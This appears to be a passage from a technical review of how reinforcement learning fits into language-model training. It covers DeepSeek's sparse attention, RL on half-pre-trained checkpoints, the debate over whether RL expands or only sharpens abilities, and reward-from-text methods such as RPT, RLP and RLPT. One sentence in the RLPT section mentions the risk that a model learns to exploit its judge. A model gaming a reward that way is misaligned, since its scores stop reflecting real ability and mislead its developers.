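*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes one such change, to attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the earlier ones. The computation in ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length, which DeepSeek called a substantial obstacle to both deployment and effective post-training. In its replacement, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small component that needs little compute scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. This cuts the main attention's comparisons by a factor of about 32 for a text of 128,000 tokens. The cut is only about a quarter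 at 4,000 tokens, so a team that compared designs on short texts would have seen little reason to adopt sparse attention.

DeepSeek made this change to the base checkpoint of an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, instead of pre-training a new one. It first trained only the new component to imitate the ordinary attention's choices. It then trained the whole model on 944 billion tokens so that it could adapt, about 6% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pre-train V3. DeepSeek gave the altered model the same post-training as V3.1-Terminus and compared the two. They had similar benchmark results and similar ratings from users who compared answers without being told which model wrote them.

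DeepSeek changed its attention mechanism after it had already done a good deal of RL, contrary to the advice to settle the architecture first. It judged the change partly by how the model performed after post-training. It had to repeat the post-training, which the advice is meant to prevent, but it kept most of the pre-training. DeepSeek also wanted to make deployment cheaper, so RL was not the only reason for the new design.

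DeepSeek kept its mixture-of-experts layers, although they were awkward for RL, and used a form of Routing Replay to stabilize them. For V4, it introduced sparse attention during pre-training, when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens. During post-training, it also prepared the model to run with many of its weights in a 4-bit format. This made rollouts faster and meant that the policy generated them with the same weights that users would get.

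## Experiments that start reinforcement learning earlier

Developers have mostly applied RL to models that had finished pre-training. Even R1-Zero, which skipped SFT, began from a fully pre-trained base model. Results from these models therefore don't establish how much pre-training is needed before RL works. The direct test is to stop pre-training at various points and try RL on the model from each one.

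### RL on half-trained models

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, ran this experiment at Harvard. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about 2.5 times what a common rule of thumb recommends for its size, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained copies of each checkpoint in three main ways:

- RL alone, using GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer
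- SFT alone, on one worked solution per problem
- SFT followed by RL on the same problems, which is the usual order

Every run continued until it stopped improving. The problems came from OpenMathInstruct, a collection modelled on two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on the first try. RL alone raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, RL alone beat SFT alone on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by RL, even though it never used the worked solutions. The three methods scored about the same on pass@8 and pass@32.

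The researchers sampled 32 answers to each problem, which gave GRPO some correct answers to learn from even at a 2% success rate. If the training problems were as hard as the test problems, about 48% of these groups would contain at least one correct answer, compared with 15% for groups of eight. The model also received a small reward for putting its answer in the right format, so it could learn something before it could do the arithmetic. The result is therefore compatible with the premise that RL needs occasional success. On easy problems, a model succeeds occasionally from very early in pre-training.

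But early RL was unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve while others that differed only in random seed succeeded. According to the team's blog post on an earlier version of the study, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers tried four seeds on the early checkpoints and reported the best. The 18% therefore shows what RL can achieve at that stage, but a typical run might do worse.

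The failures were also hard to see in the training rewards, which were nearly identical for a good run and a bad run at 4 billion tokens. On problems kept out of training, the bad run received only about 10% of the possible reward, all of it for formatting. Its pass@1 on GSM8K barely rose and its pass@32 fell. By 10 billion tokens the problem had disappeared.

RL alone did less well on MATH, where it raised scores by 5 to 10 points but never caught up with SFT alone or SFT followed by RL. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with four billion parameters, pre-trained on the same text, scored higher before and after RL, but RL improved it no more than it had the smaller model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training worked much better. RL alone then matched SFT alone and came closer to SFT followed by RL.

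More than a billion of the added tokens were worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so pre-training supplied some of what SFT normally provides. The original pre-training text already included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. A model that skips SFT may therefore still have seen many examples of how to answer a question.

The advantage of RL over SFT also depended on how many solutions were available for each problem. OpenMathInstruct has about 23 solutions per problem. When SFT used all of them, it beat RL alone on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by RL had the best pass@1. This suggests that varied demonstrations can teach methods a model rarely finds by itself.

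Outside mathematics, SFT lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. This supports Kyle Corbitt's view that RL causes less forgetting. But the learning rate in SFT was 40 times that in RL, so larger steps may account for part of the drop.

Bansal and colleagues then combined RL and SFT. At each step, one optimizer computes an RL update and another computes an SFT update from the same weights, and the weights change by the average of the two. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, this gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint and preserved general ability. Its pass@1 was lower than that of RL or SFT alone, so it is better only if several attempts are allowed.

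The study mainly concerns one small model and covers only mathematics. Its pre-training text was about 20% mathematics, a far higher share than in ordinary web text. If the mathematics was spread evenly through pre-training, the model had already trained on some 800 million tokens of it when RL first worked. Each RL run took several days, as did pre-training, while SFT took a few hours.

The experiment shows that RL can work on a model that hasn't finished pre-training, but it doesn't show that early RL would improve the finished model, because no checkpoint was pre-trained further after RL.

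### Whether RL adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities, usually called expansion, or only makes it use existing ones more reliably, called sharpening. Expansion raises pass@k even for large k, while sharpening raises only pass@1. If RL can only sharpen, every ability has to come from another kind of training first.

Bansal and colleagues found that RL after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. When they skipped SFT and applied RL directly to the same checkpoint, both measures rose. They suspect that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, leaving little to discover through RL. However, a weak checkpoint also has more room to improve on pass@32, and 32 attempts is a small number by the standards of this debate.

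The case for sharpening rests largely on work by Yue and colleagues in 2025. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) summarizes their finding that RLVR can raise pass@1 while reducing the range of problems a model solves when given many attempts, across several algorithms and model families. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further, arguing that RL cannot expand what a model can do because it never introduces token choices outside the base model's distribution. Taken literally, this proves little, because a language model gives every token some probability. The practical question is whether RL can make an answer common when the base model would almost never produce it.

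Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that RL raised first-try accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) from 94.5% to 96.9%. They call this sharpening because the base model could already solve nearly all the problems. But the share left unsolved fell from 5.5% to 3.1%, which counts as expansion under Bansal's definition. Their better evidence for sharpening comes from simple classifiers they trained to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. These classifiers did about equally well at all 13 checkpoints, so RL had not given the model a noticeably clearer representation of mistakes.

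A falling pass@256 doesn't prove that RL teaches nothing new. Raising a problem's success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% lifts its pass@256 from 23% to 40%, but raising it from 10% to 20% adds almost nothing because pass@256 is already close to 100%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) therefore attributes the decline to continued training on problems the model can already solve. In the paper's experiments, training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. Some problems that the model couldn't solve at the start also became solvable during ordinary RLVR.

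*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views: small gains in the reliability of each step compound over a long problem. At 90% reliability per step, a model has less than a 1% chance of solving a 100-step problem even once in 256 attempts. At 98%, it solves the problem on the first try about 13% of the time. RL has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that was previously out of reach.

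RL also does more than make the base model's likely answers more likely. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO. A sampling method that had this effect on the base model did not consistently match the gain from RL on competition problems. In another test, the base model wrote the answers, but a small fraction of its tokens were replaced with the RL model's choices. This produced more varied answers and a higher pass@256 than the RL model itself. Some of the benefit of RL apparently comes from a few decisions, such as checking whether two sets of solutions overlap, and can be gained without all of the loss of variety.

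RL can extend what a model can do, but it builds on steps that the model already sometimes gets right. The model has to learn those steps in earlier training, though pre-training doesn't have to be complete before RL starts.

### Rewards from ordinary text

RLVR needs problems with known answers, which are scarce compared with web text. Several groups have tried to get rewards from the text itself, so that RL can become part of pre-training. In each method below, the model writes some reasoning before it predicts what comes next.

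| Method | What earns a reward | Starting model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) | The exact next piece of text | A 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning | Next-token accuracy of 45.1%, against 41.6% before |
| RLP | A higher probability for the true next token | Pre-trained base models | Average score of a small model up from 30.3 to 36.0 |
| RLPT | A sentence with the same meaning as the real one | Base models after a short SFT stage | AIME 2024 accuracy up from 20.6% to 27.2% |

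In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave the model a reward of 1 if its prediction exactly matched the start of the real continuation and 0 otherwise. They trained it on the text of 4,428 mathematics problems with solutions, skipping tokens that were easy to predict. Before this training, the model correctly predicted 41.6% of the easiest test tokens directly, but only 3.3% when it had to reason first. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy with reasoning to 45.1%. Most of that increase recovered accuracy the model already had when predicting directly, and the final result was 3.5 points above that starting level.

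The RPT model also did better than the original after further RL on mathematics, scoring 58.3% against 52.7%. However, RPT was applied after both pre-training and SFT, and the original had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with RL. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tried RPT on an ordinary base model.

The method also requires a lot of compute. It generates eight rollouts, or passages of reasoning, for each token, so 1,000 steps required about two million rollouts and covered at most 256,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 was pre-trained on about 58 million times as many tokens.

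RLP, from Nvidia and several universities, gives partial credit. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, define the reward as

reward = ln p(next token, given the text and the reasoning) − ln p₀(next token, given the text alone)

where p₀ comes from a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights. Suppose the next word is "moon" and the averaged model gives it a probability of 0.2. Reasoning that raises this to 0.5 earns ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, while reasoning that lowers it to 0.1 earns −0.69. Two attempts almost never get exactly the same reward, so nearly every group provides a gradient even when the model can't yet predict the word. This avoids the usual problem of rare success. The catch is that the model must already assign sensible probabilities, which it learns through ordinary pre-training.

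Computing p₀ with averaged weights keeps the feedback loop stable. With a frozen model, the comparison would soon be out of date, and with the current model, the reward would shrink towards zero.

RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base to an average score of 43.4, compared with 38.0 for continued next-token training that used about the same compute and 35 times as much text. RLP still led after both versions went through the same SFT and RLVR, but by less. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also applied RLP to a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model, using a checkpoint from 19.8 trillion tokens into pre-training, and compared it with the model at 20 trillion. RLP led by 18.5 points before post-training and by 2.8 afterwards, so SFT and RLVR would have supplied most of the early gain without it. The RL also began late, about 99% of the way through pre-training.

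The same paper partly fills the gap left by Dong and colleagues by testing RPT on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When both methods gave rewards for the same number of tokens, RPT barely changed the model's mathematics average, while RLP raised it from 36.0 to 46.0. On mathematical text, with RPT giving rewards for many more tokens, RPT reached 47.5 and RLP reached 49.6. An all-or-nothing reward can work on a base model, but it apparently needs many more attempts. A competing team ran these RPT tests, so the results may understate how well RPT can perform.

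*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RLPT, a Tencent method in which a model predicts a whole sentence, either the next one or one missing from the middle of a passage. A second model judges whether the prediction has the same meaning as the original. An early version of the judge was too strict because predictions often ran on into later sentences, so the researchers gave it several of the following sentences to compare with.

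Li and colleagues began with SFT because a base model could not follow the task's instructions well enough. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, SFT raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 30.6% to 77.8%, and RLPT then raised it to 80.8%. The gains from RLPT were larger on harder reasoning tests, and some of them remained after further RLVR. However, using a judge brings back the risk that the model learns to exploit it.

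### Training a model for the RL to come

A model can solve some problems and still respond badly to RL. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave the same RL training to two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Qwen improved steadily, and its answers gradually became longer. Llama stated a final answer at once, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores hardly rose, and on GSM8K they fell.

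Llama's low success rate doesn't fully explain this. Given a few examples in the prompt, it solved 7.4% of a set of MATH problems. At that rate, about 71% of the groups of 16 answers would have contained at least one correct answer. Its success rate during RL may have been much lower, because the prompts had no examples. Even so, the number of correct answers doesn't show whether the model reached them by a method that RL can build on.

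Wang and colleagues then gave Llama mid-training on mathematical text before RL. The quality of the text made a large difference. RL worked well after 20 billion tokens from one collection of mathematical web pages, but after the same amount from another, Llama still ended up repeating itself. Long worked solutions improved RL results but made training less stable. Raising the limit on answer length in stages, from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192, kept those runs stable for 400 steps.

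The final recipe trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on 20 billion that included worked solutions. Some of these solutions came from DeepSeek's reasoning models, so Llama learned partly by imitating models already trained with RL. After its own RL training, the best version of Llama performed about as well as Qwen. The experiment therefore shows that Llama's weakness could be fixed, but it does not separate the effect of mathematical knowledge from that of imitation.

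Ordinary tests of the base model did not show the full benefit of mid-training. Checkpoints with 70 and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same before RL, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after it. A team that stopped mid-training when the scores levelled off would have missed this gain.

A better score after SFT also doesn't guarantee a better score after RL. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained models with different forms of the SFT loss and then gave them identical RL. The models' ranking after RL differed considerably from their ranking after SFT. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version that did best on logic puzzles after SFT did worst after RL.

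Their explanation is that SFT answers often come from another model and contain steps that the trained model would rarely take by itself. RL then learns from the model's own answers, where those steps seldom appear. Their remedy, PEAR, gives each token in an SFT answer a weight based on the text that follows it:

weight = probability of the rest of the answer under the trained model / its probability under the model that wrote it

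Suppose a token in the answer is followed by two others, to which the model that wrote the answer gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.72 together. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.02 together, the first token's weight is 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03, so it has almost no effect on SFT. A product over a long answer is very noisy, so in practice the method limits extreme weights and can group tokens into blocks.

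PEAR raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy after RL from 13.1% to 38.3% on the puzzles. In the best case on the 2025 AIME, pass@8 rose from 5% to 35%, though that exam has only 30 problems. These gains may partly reflect the length of the RL runs, because in the Qwen team's experiments, models that began with different SFT data reached similar accuracy after long RL.

Zhang and colleagues also found that pass@k after SFT did not always predict which model would be best after RL. Bansal and colleagues found that a checkpoint's pass@k was a good guide, but they were comparing models with very different amounts of pre-training. So pass@k may be more useful for telling whether a model is ready for RL than for choosing between models that are ready.

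### Sutton's case for learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on RL, objects more radically to the usual order. On the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Richard Sutton*, 2025), he argued that language models learn what a person would say in a situation, while an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen when it acts. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied with the standard argument for pre-training first, that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, or prior, for learning from experience.

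Sutton rejected this because a prior has to be an initial belief about something that can turn out to be true or false. Next-token prediction has no goal, so in his view there is no right thing to say and nothing for a prior to be about. But he also said that RL defines the right action as the one that earns reward, and that people can then supply prior knowledge about it. By that reasoning, a pre-trained model should become a legitimate prior as soon as a developer adds a reward. Korbak and Perez treat it as a prior in their account of the KL penalty.

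Sutton also argued from history that starting with human knowledge need not do harm, but in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to methods that improve with more computation. This was the theme of Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, and AlphaZero is a good example. Patel answered that supporters of language models also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, but want to start from a language model. Patel added that RL on language models had already produced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton considered mathematics a special case because its rules are known, whereas the physical world has to be learned by acting in it.

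Sutton was more accepting of prior knowledge in 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" but estimated that fluent language makes up only 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that future robots might begin as copies of robots that had already learned. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of Oak Lab, went further, saying, "We can do as much pre-training as we want. That's okay." Their main objection was that a model's weights stop changing once people start using it.

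They still doubted that supervised learning deserves its central place. Sutton argued that no animal learns that way, since nobody can show it which muscles to move. The hosts replied that people learn mathematics at school, and that education passes on thousands of years of knowledge much faster than experience could. Javed agreed that an agent should learn from human culture as part of its experience. His concession matters for language because self-play alone can't teach it.

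Sutton and Javed also acknowledged that a network that updates all its weights after every new example tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. Companies can limit this by collecting data from many users and updating the model in large batches, as Cursor does with its code-completion model. Sutton believes the problem can be solved by giving each weight its own learning rate and regularly adding new random units to the network. Javed said that such a system would have to learn this way from the start, so developers could not simply convert an existing language model. Both expect results to get worse before they improve, and they haven't yet shown that their research programme can produce a model that rivals pre-trained ones.

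### Effect on the four premises

These experiments are consistent with the premise that RL needs some initial success, but they show that easy problems require little pre-training. Bansal's model could learn school arithmetic from reward after 8% of its pre-training. None of the language-model experiments began RL on an untrained network. RLP comes closest to removing the need for correct answers, relying instead on probabilities that the model learned from text.

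The evidence on instability is mixed. Bansal's RL runs were reliable enough from 10 billion tokens onwards to match the usual method on GSM8K, so an unfinished model doesn't necessarily make the feedback loop unstable. But the failed seeds before that point and Llama's repetition show that a model can be too weak or badly prepared for the loop to work.

The failed seeds also support the premise about finding faults, because the training reward did not reveal the failures. But a team that tests and perfects one stage at a time may choose the wrong model to pass on, because the best-scoring model after SFT can be the worst after RL, and extra mid-training can help RL without improving the base model's scores.

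None of these experiments compared architectures, so they barely test the advice to settle the architecture first. But they weaken the case for finalizing the pre-training data before trying any RL. In Bansal's study, the choice of text improved RL results more than quadrupling the model's size did, and a developer can discover such effects with small RL runs long before the main pre-training run ends.
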